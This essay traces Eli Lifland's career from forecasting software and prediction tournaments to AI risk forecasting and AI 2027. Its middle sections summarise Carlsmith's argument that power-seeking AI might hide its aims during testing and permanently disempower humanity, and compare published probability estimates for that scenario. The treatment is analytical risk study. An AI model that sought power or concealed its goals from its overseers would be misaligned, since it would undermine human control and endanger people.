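# Eli Lifland's move from forecasting tools to AI scenario forecasting

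## Elicit, forecasting tournaments and the founding of Sage, 2018 to 2022

Eli Lifland is an AI forecaster and a co-author of *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario, with dates, of how superintelligent AI could arrive, published in April 2025. Earlier he built forecasting software and competed in prediction tournaments on questions from vaccines to geopolitics, ranking among the best in the world. Between 2022 and 2024 he gave up most of this work to focus on the future of AI.

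Lifland came to forecasting around 2018 through *Superforecasting*, a book by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner. It describes the Good Judgment Project, a research programme in which volunteers put probabilities on geopolitical events. He joined the project's public website, Good Judgment Open, but hardly used it until 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic drew him in. He was soon active on two more sites, Metaculus and Foretell (later renamed INFER).

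All three work in much the same way. Somebody writes a question with a definite answer and a closing date, such as whether US deaths from COVID-19 will pass one million by a certain day. Users enter a probability, revise it as news comes in and argue in the comments. The site combines their probabilities into a crowd forecast and scores everyone once the answer is known. Kvarberg (2023), in *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision making*, describes how the Good Judgment researchers used such scores to pick out the best performers, then trained them to think in probabilities and put them in teams. Tetlock called these people superforecasters.

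### Ought and Elicit

Lifland's first job in forecasting was in software at Ought, a nonprofit that studied how machine learning could help people reason about hard questions. Ought came to forecasting partly through a 2020 contest run by Metaculus, which posed questions to help El Paso County, Texas, plan its pandemic response and offered a reward for tools that would make forecasting easier to scale. According to *2020: Forecasting in Review*, Ought won first place with Ergo, a programming library for combining models with human judgement, then partnered with Metaculus and developed Elicit.

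Elicit later became known as a research assistant that uses language models to find and summarise papers, but in 2020 it was a tool for writing down beliefs as probabilities. A user split the possible answers to a question into ranges, gave each range a probability, and shared a snapshot of the resulting curve for others to dispute. Lifland, then an intern at Ought, used it in comments on the web forum LessWrong under the username elifland. He forecast Seattle house prices from a property website's records, settling on what he called a boring median of no change. He also forecast the progress of quantum computers, a subject in which he admitted to having no background.

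Ought also connected Elicit to LessWrong so that readers could put a probability on a yes-or-no question inside a post. Lifland answered users' questions about the integration. He told them that Elicit kept a history of everyone's predictions but didn't let anyone lock in an answer. At first, users who wanted to link their LessWrong and Elicit accounts had to email Lifland, who would link the two manually.

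### The tournament record

Good Judgment Open grades its users by the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the probabilities a person gave and what happened. On a question with two outcomes, the site adds the squared gaps for both. If a forecaster gives an event an 80% chance and it happens, the forecast is off by 0.2 on "yes" (0.8 against 1) and by 0.2 on "no" (0.2 against 0), so it scores 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. If the event doesn't happen, the same forecast scores 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, always forecasting 50% scores 0.5, and complete certainty in the wrong answer scores 2.

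Squaring the gaps heavily penalizes exaggeration. If the true chance is 80%, a forecaster who says 80% can expect an average score of 0.32. One who rounds up to 95% can expect a worse score, about 0.37, because the rare misses add so much to the average.

Lifland's score in 2022 was 0.23, against a median of 0.301 for other people on the same questions. Someone whose probabilities were exactly right would average about 0.23 by giving 87% to the likelier side of every question, and about 0.30 by giving 82%. He had made 964 forecasts on 139 questions, so luck alone probably doesn't explain the gap. But he cautioned that the gap was somewhat inflated because, after tips from other forecasters, he had sometimes picked questions where the crowd looked badly wrong. Samotsvety, his forecasting team, lists the ratio of score to median for twelve of its members, and eight of them had a better ratio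 than his 0.76. They answered different questions, so the comparison is rough.

His best results came on INFER. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology started the site under the name Foretell to bring crowd forecasts into policy. Lifland ranked first on its all-time leaderboard in September 2022 and still did in February 2024. He, Misha Yagudin and Nuño Sempere were the core of Samotsvety, which won INFER's team competition in each of the first two seasons. INFER scores are relative to the crowd, and lower scores are better. In 2020 the team scored −0.912, against −0.062 for the runners-up. In 2021 it scored −3.259, against −0.889 for the next team and −0.267 for the site's own group of "Pro Forecasters".

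The 2021 win deserves more weight than the 2020 one. In *Forecasting Newsletter September 2020* (2020), Sempere, then sixth on the site with Lifland twelfth, attributed the team's high place partly to a lack of competition, because few people had joined and many of them did not keep their forecasts up to date. By 2021 the team was competing against about fifty professionals. Lifland's individual place in the 2020 season is uncertain, because Samotsvety's account puts him first in one passage and fifth or lower in another.

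Lifland was most critical of his own record on Metaculus. He was ninth on its overall leaderboard in the summer of 2022, which he attributed to having predicted on nearly every question for about a year. The site awarded points for each question, so users could climb by forecasting on more of them. Around the start of 2021, when he ranked fifth for recently resolved questions, he compared his accuracy with the crowd's and at first found it slightly worse. A larger sample then put him slightly ahead, and he conceded that this weakened his case. He still thought that a program that merely copied the crowd's forecast every day would have made the top ten. Other users had noticed the same thing. Young (2021), in *What stops you doing more forecasting?*, complained that the easiest way to climb the leaderboard was to forecast on everything, "Not well, but just to do it".

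Where Metaculus ran separate tournaments the evidence is cleaner. Lifland came first in one on vaccines and second in one run with *The Economist* in 2021. He won the first of two quick COVID-19 rounds and came twelfth in the second. His mistakes had a pattern, too. On questions that asked for a number, his ranges were too narrow, so that reality landed in the extremes more often than he had allowed. He also kept underestimating new waves of COVID-19, having assumed that herd immunity would end the pandemic, and he lost 212 points on the date of the millionth American death. (He did worse still on AI, with larger consequences for his career.)

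All this made him a top forecaster by any ordinary standard. But when another writer called him a superforecaster, he objected that he was not one "(TM)". Good Judgment, the company that grew out of Tetlock's project, awards that title, and he did not hold it.

### Doubts about crowd forecasting

Winning did not settle what the forecasts were for, and Lifland took up that question in "Bottlenecks to more impactful crowd forecasting", a post on the online forum of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. The post seems to date from the last months of 2021, because it cites a nuclear risk tournament that Metaculus had just begun that October, according to Sempere (2021) in *Forecasting Newsletter*, and links to an article that Sempere published on 22 October.

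Lifland had a hunch that crowd forecasts could help with large decisions, such as which causes a charity should fund or whether AI safety researchers should prepare for fast or slow progress, but he knew of few cases in which they had. He reasoned that a crowd forecast can change a decision only if someone writes a question whose answer bears on it, the forecasters are accurate and trustworthy enough, and the people deciding are willing to listen.

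His short list of possible successes came mostly from the pandemic, including the El Paso questions and a tournament for Virginia's health department. Even the Virginia case is doubtful. Metaculus said the work had informed crucial decisions, but Sempere noted that the forecasters competed for a prize pool of only $1,000, and thought a department that really relied on them would have paid far more.

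Lifland thought the limited influence of crowd forecasts had more to do with the forecasts themselves than with decision-makers' reluctance to use them. When he shared a draft on the EA Forum, a reader called Lizka objected that organisations keen on crowd forecasts were surely the exception. He granted that he might be wrong, but replied that even the keen ones were getting little of use. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, had paid for a Metaculus tournament on AI progress. Each question drew 25 to 35 forecasters and hardly any discussion, and most of the skill lay in extending a trend line. Rethink Priorities, a research group, had posted questions on animal welfare, and most of the comments under them came from their own author. Speaking as a forecaster, Lifland said he would not have trusted the results as a substantial input to an important decision.

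Another commenter replied that this set the bar too high. For many important choices, the commenter argued, every available input is poor, so it makes sense to gather several with different weaknesses and see where they agree. This is a fair argument against discarding crowd forecasts, but it doesn't address Lifland's complaint that they added little for the effort.

The first of the three bottlenecks he named was the questions themselves. He thought a useful question should address a real disagreement, resolve soon, be answerable by a generalist and require judgement where past data give no clear answer. Few questions meet all four criteria. Sempere (2021) had similarly concluded, in *An estimate of the value of Metaculus questions*, that most of the site's questions do not directly influence any decision. Lifland's favourite remedy was to start from two people who disagree. For example,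 one might see a 50% chance that AI will transform the world by 2030, while the other thinks the chance won't reach 50% until after 2100. The question writer would then find the soonest event to which their views imply different probabilities, and ask the crowd to forecast it. The outcome would give everyone some evidence about who is right.

Lifland's next concern was how forecasters spent their effort. Some questions matter orders of magnitude more than others, but the platforms gave them roughly equal weight, and so did forecasters. He gave himself as an example. To climb the Metaculus leaderboard, he had spent several months predicting and then updating on every question due to resolve within the next year and a half. He later thought he should have studied a few important questions in depth. He proposed giving such questions more points or prize money, and preferred this to recruiting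 more forecasters. That autumn, Sempere reported a finding that supports him. Extra forecasters on Metaculus improved accuracy only slightly beyond the first ten or so. A question with thirty contributors who each spend a few minutes on it would therefore benefit more from extra time per person than from extra people.

The remaining bottleneck was secrecy. Lifland noticed that when he explained his reasoning, the crowd moved towards his number, which gave him a reason to keep quiet. That incentive can be strong on a site that ranks people by their lead over the crowd. If he says 80%, the crowd says 50% and the event happens, he scores 0.08 to the crowd's 0.5, where lower is better, so he leads by 0.42. If he first posts a good argument and the crowd moves to 75%, its score falls to 0.125 and his lead to 0.045. He has made the public forecast much better and lost nearly all the credit. Requiring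 comments did not help much. The AI tournament demanded three from each entrant, and most people wrote something brief and uninformative. Cash prizes could make the problem worse, because forecasters who shared their reasoning could lose money by it. Lifland suggested prizes for comments that change other people's forecasts, contests between teams, and scoring rules that credit each person for what they add to the group's accuracy.

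One defence of the platforms is that, even without these changes, they may help thousands of people reason a little better, though the benefit is too diffuse to measure. Lifland was sceptical because it takes a fair amount of work to write a good question and find forecasters for it, and a few decisions matter so much more than the rest that he expected them to account for nearly all the value.

Lifland was still hopeful enough to try some of the remedies. In early 2022 he and Yagudin set up the Impactful Forecasting Prize, which paid for written explanations of forecasts on selected Metaculus questions. The winner would receive $2,000, and entries were due by 11 March, according to a notice in an archive of items from the blog *Astral Codex Ten*.

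### Sage and Quantified Intuitions

The larger attempt was Sage, which Lifland founded in 2022 with Aaron Ho, with Yagudin as a part-time adviser. The money came from the FTX Future Fund, the philanthropic fund of a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed later that year. Sage set out to build a forecasting platform and to pay a team of skilled forecasters to answer questions that would matter to high-impact research. It came close to being a test of Lifland's post, whether or not he intended one, because it reduced two of the obstacles he had described. Forecasters who are paid and work as a team have less reason to chase points or keep secrets from each other.

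Ho and Lifland built a working test version of the platform, but the forecasting pilot went less well. Sage gave two reasons when it announced its next project, *Quantified Intuitions* (2022). Good forecasters had too little time, and the team found it hard to write questions that were relevant to the central disagreements in AI governance and would also have clear answers. Lifland's post had listed this difficulty with questions as the first bottleneck, and it remained despite the funding.

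Sage turned to training with Quantified Intuitions, a website for practising calibration. The EA Forum's *Forecasting and estimation* defines a person as calibrated if the things they call X% likely happen X% of the time. Most people are overconfident, and practice with quick feedback can correct this.

The site opened with two apps. In the calibration game, players give a range for some fact and say how sure they are that it contains the true answer. For example, a player might be 80% sure that between 700 million and 1.5 billion people were alive in 1820. That range is correct, since the figure was a little over one billion. One answer isn't enough to judge a player's calibration, but over fifty such questions, about forty of the ranges should contain the answer. If only twenty-five do, the player's ranges are too narrow, a mistake Lifland himself made on Metaculus. In the other app, Pastcasting,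 players forecast old questions from Metaculus and Good Judgment Open whose answers they don't know. They learn the result immediately, whereas a live question might take a year to resolve.

Ho wrote most of the code. The announcement was posted on 20 September 2022, according to Lifland's list of posts on LessWrong. By then he had left his role running Sage and become a part-time adviser. He had left within about six months of starting it, probably around the middle of the year, partly for personal reasons. According to the announcement, he also left because he had come to think that AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, was extremely important, and that crowd forecasting was not a promising way to work on it.

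After Lifland stopped leading Sage, it released Fatebook, a tool for recording personal predictions, in July 2023. It later released AI Digest, a site of interactive explainers about AI, and AI Village, a public experiment in which AI agents work together on open-ended goals. Lifland still advises Sage, according to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. By 2024, however, he was publicly questioning, under the name elifland, whether forecasting projects deserved their grants.

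## The AI forecasts he missed and his study of AI risk, 2022 to 2023

Lifland's worst forecasts were about two tests of language models, MATH and MMLU. MATH consists of math contest problems for which the model has to produce the answer itself. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exams ranging from high school to postgraduate level. When MATH appeared in early 2021, the best model got about 7% of it right. MATH's creators wrote that accuracy was rising very slowly with model size and that substantial progress would need better algorithms.

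In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor whose group had produced the MATH benchmark, set up a contest on Hypermind, a site where professional forecasters earn money for accuracy. Entrants predicted the best score any model would reach on four benchmarks by June 30 in each year from 2022 to 2025. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reported that the first year's forecasts did badly. The crowd's central forecast for MATH was 12.7%, and the actual score was 50.3%. The miss on MMLU was smaller, with a forecast of 57.1% and an actual score of 68%, but both results fell in the far tails of the ranges the forecasters had given.

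Timing made the MATH result look worse. On 30 June, the last day that counted, Google published the model that scored 50.3%. A delay of one day would have spared the forecasters much of the embarrassment, but their view of AI progress would have been no more accurate. They had not expected a score above 50% until 2025, and Steinhardt had found even that forecast surprisingly high.

Steinhardt singled out Lifland's MATH forecast as further off than the crowd's. Lifland replied that the post showed the wrong chart, and he supplied the right one but admitted that it looked little better. Hypermind capped how wide a range a forecaster could enter. Lifland thought there was a 40% chance that the cap explained why the MMLU result fell outside his range, but he was 90% sure that the MATH result would have landed above his 95th percentile even without the cap.

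Steinhardt had separately paid Lifland's team, Samotsvety, about $2,500 to forecast the 2026 MATH score using Elicit, which did not cap the range and so could not excuse a low forecast. The team gave only about a one in four chance that models would score above 50.3% by then, but models reached that score four years early.

Reviewing his forecasting record in July 2022, Lifland offered two explanations. He had underestimated how many easy improvements remained for the many researchers drawn to the field by GPT-3, the large language model OpenAI released in 2020. He had also paid too little attention to how quickly models had improved on earlier language benchmarks. On one of them, SuperGLUE, models passed the human score in about a year and a half. The AI researcher Owain Evans made a similar point in a comment on Steinhardt's post, noting that scores on a test called LAMBADA had risen from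 7.3% to 49% within a year of its release. MATH would still have surprised a forecaster who started from cases like these, but less so.

The rest of his record on AI was middling, even though he ranked first on INFER. He came 70th of 146 in the 2022 round of Arising Intelligence, Hypermind's AI contest, which was slightly above average because most other entrants had also missed badly. In Forecasting AI Progress, Open Philanthropy's Metaculus tournament, he was 15th overall, which he thought poor for such a small field. In at least one round he had extended the trend in the number of AI papers without allowing for seasonal variation.

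### What he changed

Before the MATH result, Lifland's timelines were close to those of Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, at a little over 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. In July 2022 Lifland raised his figure for 2036 to about 20% and moved his median to about 2050. He was still somewhat sceptical that ever larger versions of GPT would lead to human-level AI, but less so than before, and he thought he should generally trust his scepticism less.

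He changed a narrower forecast much more, moving his median for an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, from 2047 to 2033. AI reached that standard in July 2025, when systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the year's six problems. His revision had removed nearly two thirds of the error in his original forecast.

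Lifland admitted that he had no good method for any of this. He adjusted his timelines based on a rough sense of how surprised he was, and called the procedure brittle. He could not say which abilities AI still lacked, or what result would convince him that one of them was close, and he suspected that very few people could.

One commenter thought he should have moved further, because the forecasts had all underestimated progress and human-level AI would therefore probably come sooner than expected too. The commenter also distrusted detailed theories of AI, since they kept failing, and preferred to estimate from how long other grand technical challenges had taken. This gave a median of about 35 years, which the commenter thought should be shortened because recent progress had been fast.

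Lifland replied that a few benchmarks were limited evidence, and that an earlier analysis of Metaculus's AI questions had found weak signs of the opposite error. He also noted that his median was already only 28 years away. He had started from a report on timelines by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, then pushed the date back because AI might run short of training data or hit obstacles nobody had thought of. He had now brought it forward again because of MATH, influenced also by the writings of Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who expected transformative AI much sooner.

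His caution was reasonable given what he knew. The errors in Steinhardt's contest did not all point the same way, because progress on the fourth benchmark, which tests whether image classifiers can withstand deliberate attempts to fool them, was slower than the crowd had forecast. The next year's forecasts also went better. Steinhardt entered his own in July 2022, and both results fell within the range he expected (Steinhardt, 2023, *AI forecasting two years in*). The Metaculus crowd did slightly better. So people could correct for the earlier surprise, at least when forecasting a year ahead. Correcting a forecast for 2050 is harder because forecasters can't check for decades whether the correction was the right size.

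### Becoming an "AI thinker"

When Lifland left Sage in 2022, he started a document titled "Experiment: Becoming an AI Thinker". He wanted to read about AI risk and write down what he thought, to find out whether he was suited to working on it. As a student, before joining Ought, he had already done some research on making AI systems robust to attack.

He first planned to read a series of debates between researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), known for its pessimism about AI, and people who disagreed with them. Yagudin suggested a report by Joseph Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy instead. They read it a section at a time, wrote up their reactions and then argued about them for an hour and a half, three or four times a week. Lifland recalled that this went on for perhaps six weeks. They then went through the published reviews of the report in the same way, discussing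 whether they sided with Carlsmith or the reviewer wherever the two disagreed. Reading the report and its reviews took them at least two months.

Lifland later said that the report had probably helped nudge him to work on AI sooner. He explained that when the arguments for AI risk were sketchy, people had to rely on vague feelings, and that it was easier to commit to the subject once someone had set out the reasoning. He said he was already convinced of AI's importance before the experiment began, so the report may have hastened his move but is unlikely to have started it.

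Lifland's LessWrong page lists six posts on AI from 23 August to 30 September 2022, including a long survey of what each group working on technical alignment was doing and why.

### Carlsmith's argument and Lifland's numbers

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) considered AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand the world well enough to see how power over humans would help their plans. He called them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. The worry is that such a system, if its goals are wrong, will have reason to gain and keep power, since power helps with almost any goal.

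Carlsmith broke the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six claims. He gave each a probability assuming all the earlier ones were true, so multiplying the six gives the chance of the whole sequence. For example, he thought APS systems had a 65% chance of becoming feasible and, if they did, there was an 80% chance of strong incentives to build them. The chance of both is 0.65 × 0.80, or 52%.

Lifland used the same six steps in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2022), which he posted on 30 September.

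| Claim, assuming those above it | Carlsmith | Running product | Lifland | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% | 59% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look worth deploying | 40% | 21% | 75% | 44% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 90% | 39% |
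| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% | 80% | 32% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5% | 95% | 30% |

Lifland and Carlsmith agreed exactly on when the technology would arrive, so Lifland's shorter timelines do not explain why his answer was six times as high as Carlsmith's. Most of the gap comes from the third and fifth claims. If Carlsmith had used Lifland's figures for only those two claims, he would have arrived at 19%.

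On the third claim, Carlsmith thought that training hard against visible power-seeking might remove most of it, and that a system would need a fairly particular set of motives to hide its aims during testing. On the fifth, he stressed that a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, falls far short of the loss of all human control, and that people would have strong reasons to act before things went that far.

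Lifland objected mainly to the report's framing. Carlsmith's steps lead readers to ask how likely a particular system is to take over, but Lifland thought they should ask how likely the world is to reach a state where well-behaved systems are in place and almost no chance remains that anyone will deploy a dangerous one. He compared this state to the "win conditions" that good players look for in strategy board games, positions from which they can feel confident of winning.

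The difference matters because there may be many actors. If ten developers each had an independent 10% chance of losing control of a system that then takes over, the chance that at least one would fail is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, even though each developer looks fairly safe. The true figure would be lower because real developers would learn from each other's accidents, but someone who pictures a single developer could easily miss the effect.

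Carlsmith replied that the chance of reaching a good future depends on many things his report left out, including human misuse of AI and disasters unrelated to AI. He granted that the report could have said more about the need for a situation in which nobody deploys dangerous systems. Lifland accepted that the wider question would be harder, but maintained that even someone who cares only about obvious catastrophes has to know which situations are stable enough to prevent them. Lifland seems right about this, but his argument shows only that readers' estimates may be too low, not that 80% is a better figure than 40% for the fifth claim.

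He put the total risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at 35 to 40%, which included disasters that would not follow the six steps. For example, someone might deploy a system that did not look safe, or use an obedient one to do harm. In July he had guessed that his estimate for 2100 would end up between 20 and 60%.

Both men considered these numbers uncertain. Carlsmith's result ranged from about 1% to 40% depending on whether he used optimistic or pessimistic inputs, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood. By May 2022 he had raised his central estimate to more than 10%.

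### The other reviewers

Lifland was the third most worried of the twelve reviewers whose estimates Carlsmith eventually listed. Eight of the others put the risk below 10%. Lifland also read less worried reviewers, and one of the three reviews he found most useful was by Ben Garfinkel, who put the risk at 0.4% and thought it might be easy to train AI systems out of seeking power.

The reviewers above him wrote the other two. Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, used a shorter, three-step version of the argument. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares (2021) gave the steps probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He thought most of the remaining hope lay in AI taking longer to arrive than he expected.

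He thought even 77% was a little low, because of what he called the multi-stage fallacy. People dislike giving any claim a probability near 100%, so the more steps an argument has, the lower the combined probability becomes. Six steps at 80% each multiply to 26%, and six at 95% to 74%. People also tend to forget that when they estimate the fifth step, they should assume the first four have already gone badly.

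Kokotajlo's answers show how much this can matter. His six figures multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. In a comment on Carlsmith's *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), he attributed the difference to the fallacy. Carlsmith had anticipated the problem and redone his own calculation with three steps, which again gave about 5%, though he admitted that by then he was used to thinking in six. He also warned that a short argument can hide how many things have to go wrong.

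### Samotsvety's forecasts

Lifland had also taken the report to Samotsvety, which discussed it section by section over several weekly meetings. He expected a lot of scepticism, but nearly everyone gave at least a 5% chance that power-seeking AI would disempower humanity by 2070, and many gave 10% or more. Another forecaster, Peter Wildeford, asked for the team's full numbers, and the FTX Foundation wanted forecasts too, so Lifland surveyed the members and published the results on 9 September 2022.

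Samotsvety gave a 25% chance that misaligned AI would take over by 2100, provided no other catastrophe came first, while Lifland himself gave 35%. The team put the chance of transformative AI by 2100 at 81%, and Lifland put it at 80%. The team also gave a 32% chance of AGI, roughly AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labour, within twenty years. If AGI arrived by 2070, they saw a 38% chance that AI of some kind would cause an existential catastrophe.

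To combine the eleven answers to each question, Lifland dropped the highest and the lowest and took the geometric mean of the remaining odds. If one person says 10% and another says 50%, their odds are 1 to 9 and 1 to 1. The geometric mean of 1/9 and 1 is 1/3, or a probability of 25%. The ordinary average of the two probabilities would be 30%.

Individual estimates of a takeover by 2100 ranged from 3% to 91.5%, a wide disagreement that the single figure of 25% does not show. The team had chosen the forecasters mostly for their accuracy on other questions. Although they were skilled at forecasting elections and epidemics, they evidently did not share a view of AI.

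Their answers were also not independent of Lifland's, because most members had read or at least skimmed the same report and he had helped to start the group. He knew that many of them came from effective altruism, where worry about AI is common, so he calculated separate figures for the five who had not been deeply involved in the movement when they joined. These five put the chance of a takeover at 14%, though they thought transformative AI by 2100 slightly more likely than the full group did. But the 14% leaves out the highest and lowest estimates, so it is based on only three people's answers.

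Lifland ranked the team's combined forecast above one from superforecasters, though he admitted he was biased. He ranked both below the views of people such as Cotra and Carlsmith, who had good judgement and had spent a very long time on the question.

Superforecasters gave a much lower answer when Good Judgment put Carlsmith's six claims to them. Their combined estimate for the whole scenario was 1%, according to Carlsmith (2023), *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. They were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three claims, and gave the third 58% to his 40%. The big difference was over what would happen after deployment. They gave only a 5% chance that a trillion-dollar failure would grow into the loss of human control, while Lifland had given 80%. Multiplying their six medians gives about 0.2%, well below their 1% for the whole scenario,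 an error in the direction Soares had warned about. Carlsmith moved only somewhat towards them, because their written arguments had not persuaded him and he doubted that their record on short-term questions was much guide to a forecast for 2070.

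## Why he came to favour long research over crowd forecasts, 2023 to 2024

Lifland also doubted that skill at forecasting short-term questions was a good guide to someone's judgment about AI risk. He explained why in an interview with Ozzie Gooen, who runs the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, a nonprofit that builds forecasting and estimation tools. They probably spoke around the start of 2023, because both men mention ChatGPT and the collapse of FTX as recent events.

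Lifland told Gooen that people use the word "forecasting" for two quite different kinds of work. On sites like Metaculus, each member of the crowd spends at most a few hours on a question. At a research organisation such as AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, one person might spend several months on a question and write a report. Lifland thought the quick kind could rarely add much on AI risk, especially if the forecasters knew little about AI. The field was still too young to have good ways of breaking the problem down, and forecasters could not develop them in a few hours.

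Adding more forecasters doesn't correct an error they all share. Suppose each forecaster's squared error has two parts, 1 from personal quirks and 1 from a shared blind spot. Averaging ten forecasts cuts the first part to about 0.1 but leaves the second at 1, so the total falls from 2 to 1.1. Averaging a hundred lowers it only to 1.01. The shared part remains until somebody finds the blind spot. Something like this happened in the MATH contest, where most entrants underestimated progress, so the average did too.

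Lifland's example of long research was Carlsmith's report, which he valued mainly because other people could build on its reasoning. Gooen remarked that a 10% risk and a 90% risk would lead to many of the same decisions, and Lifland agreed that the final number often mattered little. His own estimate for misaligned AI had already drifted from 30% to perhaps 35 or 40%. They were right about anyone deciding whether to take the problem seriously, since 10% is enough, but someone deciding whether to support a halt to AI development would care a great deal which figure was correct. Quick forecasts had not settled the figure either, as the spread of answers within Samotsvety had shown.

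He also wanted more people to write concrete stories of how AI might take over. A few existed, including one by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and one by the writer Gwern about an AI called Clippy. Lifland thought the field should work out what kinds of catastrophe could happen, and which AI systems and people might cause them, before estimating their probabilities. He wasn't sure this work had got far enough for the probabilities to be useful.

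Hardly anyone did this sort of work, and he thought the main reason was that it offered no career path. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, could direct people to technical research or policy, but not to big-picture AI strategy. Open Philanthropy's team was small and did not want to expand quickly. Karnofsky had published a list of strategic questions to attract researchers, but in Lifland's view it had mostly failed. The work also demands broad knowledge of AI and policy, and visible progress can take a long time.

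Lifland got around this by reviewing what others had written. In a 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, he recalled finding this the most useful and manageable way to start. Besides Carlsmith's report, he had reviewed Tom Davidson's model of AI takeoff and *What We Owe the Future*, a book on the ethics of the long-term future. He still recommended the method to beginners, but warned that partial progress was harder on scenarios than on models of timelines. He also said that nobody else had produced a plausible scenario running all the way to superintelligence.

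### The 2024 comment

Early in 2024, Open Philanthropy announced a grant programme for forecasting, and Lifland responded with a long comment on the EA Forum. He wrote that effective altruists significantly overrate quick forecasting, including prediction markets, as a cause to fund, though the rest of the world significantly underrates it. Most of Open Philanthropy's past forecasting grants seemed to him much less valuable than its AI safety grants.

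Lifland had a stake in both kinds of work. He was already doing AI forecasting research and wrote the first draft of *AI 2027* in early 2024, but he was also affiliated with Sage and Samotsvety, the kind of groups that a forecasting programme might fund.

Much of the comment was about superforecasters, whose opinions he thought effective altruists overrated. To earn the title, a person has to make about a hundred forecasts on Good Judgment Open, and few people do, so superforecasters are only the best of a small group. Lifland guessed, very roughly, that 30 to 60% of people working full-time on AI safety would qualify if they put in the time. He also suspected that the returns to practice diminished quickly.

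He also did not accept that superforecasters generally beat specialists. He gave the example of a grant-maker deciding whether to fund an organisation. The decision is a forecast of what the grant will achieve, and most people would expect an experienced grant-maker to make it much better than a superforecaster. Choosing the best move in a chess game can also be treated as a forecast, and chess players are obviously better at it. Lifland thought a question's complexity and the specialist knowledge it required mattered more than whether it was short-term and had a clear answer. Many people assume that superforecasters do well on short-term questions with clear answers and that experts do better on other questions. He imagined a spectrum from geopolitics to chess and said it was very unclear where long-term AI forecasts belonged on it.

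This claim is weaker than saying that AI experts forecast AI better, and his evidence supported only the weaker claim. He cited a review by the research group Arb that he thought had debunked the popular claim that superforecasters outdo intelligence analysts who have classified information. When someone later asserted that superforecasters systematically outperform experts, he replied, as elifland, that nobody had established this. The MATH contest showed that generalists can forecast AI badly, but not that specialists would have done better.

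Lifland complained that the forecasting platforms Metaculus and INFER had shown little public benefit for the money Open Philanthropy had given them. He allowed that they might have influenced decisions in private, but he was sceptical. He also wasn't sure they were worth their users' time. He had been "somewhat addicted" to Metaculus and then to Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, and had spent longer on them than he thought wise. He also disliked the argument that a superforecaster's probability is more persuasive because it has science behind it. He had no decisive objection, but the argument felt "slimy" given his doubts about superforecasters.

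### The forecasting he still wanted

He still supported forecasting, and put AI tools for forecasting and reasoning at the top of his list of promising grants. His examples included Elicit and FutureSearch, a startup building an AI forecaster. He expected the next generation of models to improve these tools substantially, but worried that people would ignore even good AI forecasts when the truth threatened their status or their group's beliefs.

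Forecasts of specific AI dangers came next. These would come from people with relevant expertise, an excellent forecasting record or ideally both, and could help AI companies decide which safeguards a new model needs. He mentioned a study in which Malcolm Murray, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, was asking experts how likely and how harmful various AI risks were. He also saw some promise in structured reviews of long reports, although he thought the superforecasters' review of Carlsmith's six claims had not been very useful.

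He was lukewarm about prize tournaments on AI. The earlier ones had been poor, but AI had since become more capable and there were more interesting things to predict. He also thought it was worth searching more thoroughly for questions on which disagreeing AI safety researchers would make different predictions, the remedy he had favoured in his "Bottlenecks" post. This was still difficult. Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, had argued at length about how fast AI would take off but had found only one bet loosely related to their dispute.

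If Carlsmith's report counts as forecasting, Lifland was promoting forecasting all along and objecting only to one style of it. The question of what counts as forecasting came up in April 2024, when FutureSearch argued in *The Rationale Shaped Hole at the Heart of Forecasting* that forecasters' reasons and models are often worth more than their final numbers, and that most of this value is wasted. Lifland had reviewed a draft and agreed with most of it. But in his comments as elifland, he objected to calling the remedy better forecasting, because almost any intellectual task ends in a judgement about the future, and attaching a number to research doesn't make it the same activity as superforecasting. He thought such research and superforecasting could complement each other, and that the research generally deserved more attention at the time.

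An Open Philanthropy grant-maker disagreed that forecasting implied little effort. He suggested that research counts as forecasting when its reasoning is tightly linked to a numerical forecast. Lifland pointed out that this would include several of Open Philanthropy's own long reports, which he did not expect the new programme to cover. The grant-maker replied that what mattered was how much of the work went into quantifying uncertainty rather than establishing facts or analysing arguments. That distinction is sensible, but it does not answer Lifland's practical point, because paying for a hundred people's quick guesses is different from paying for one person's year of work, even if both produce a percentage.

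### How much depended on timelines

Lifland said he preferred forecasting grants related to AI partly because of his AI timelines. He gave about a 15% chance of superintelligence by around 2027 (he first wrote 10%), with a median in the late 2030s. In July 2022, his median for transformative AI had been about 2050. Superintelligence is probably the harder milestone, so his timelines had shortened by at least a decade in under two years.

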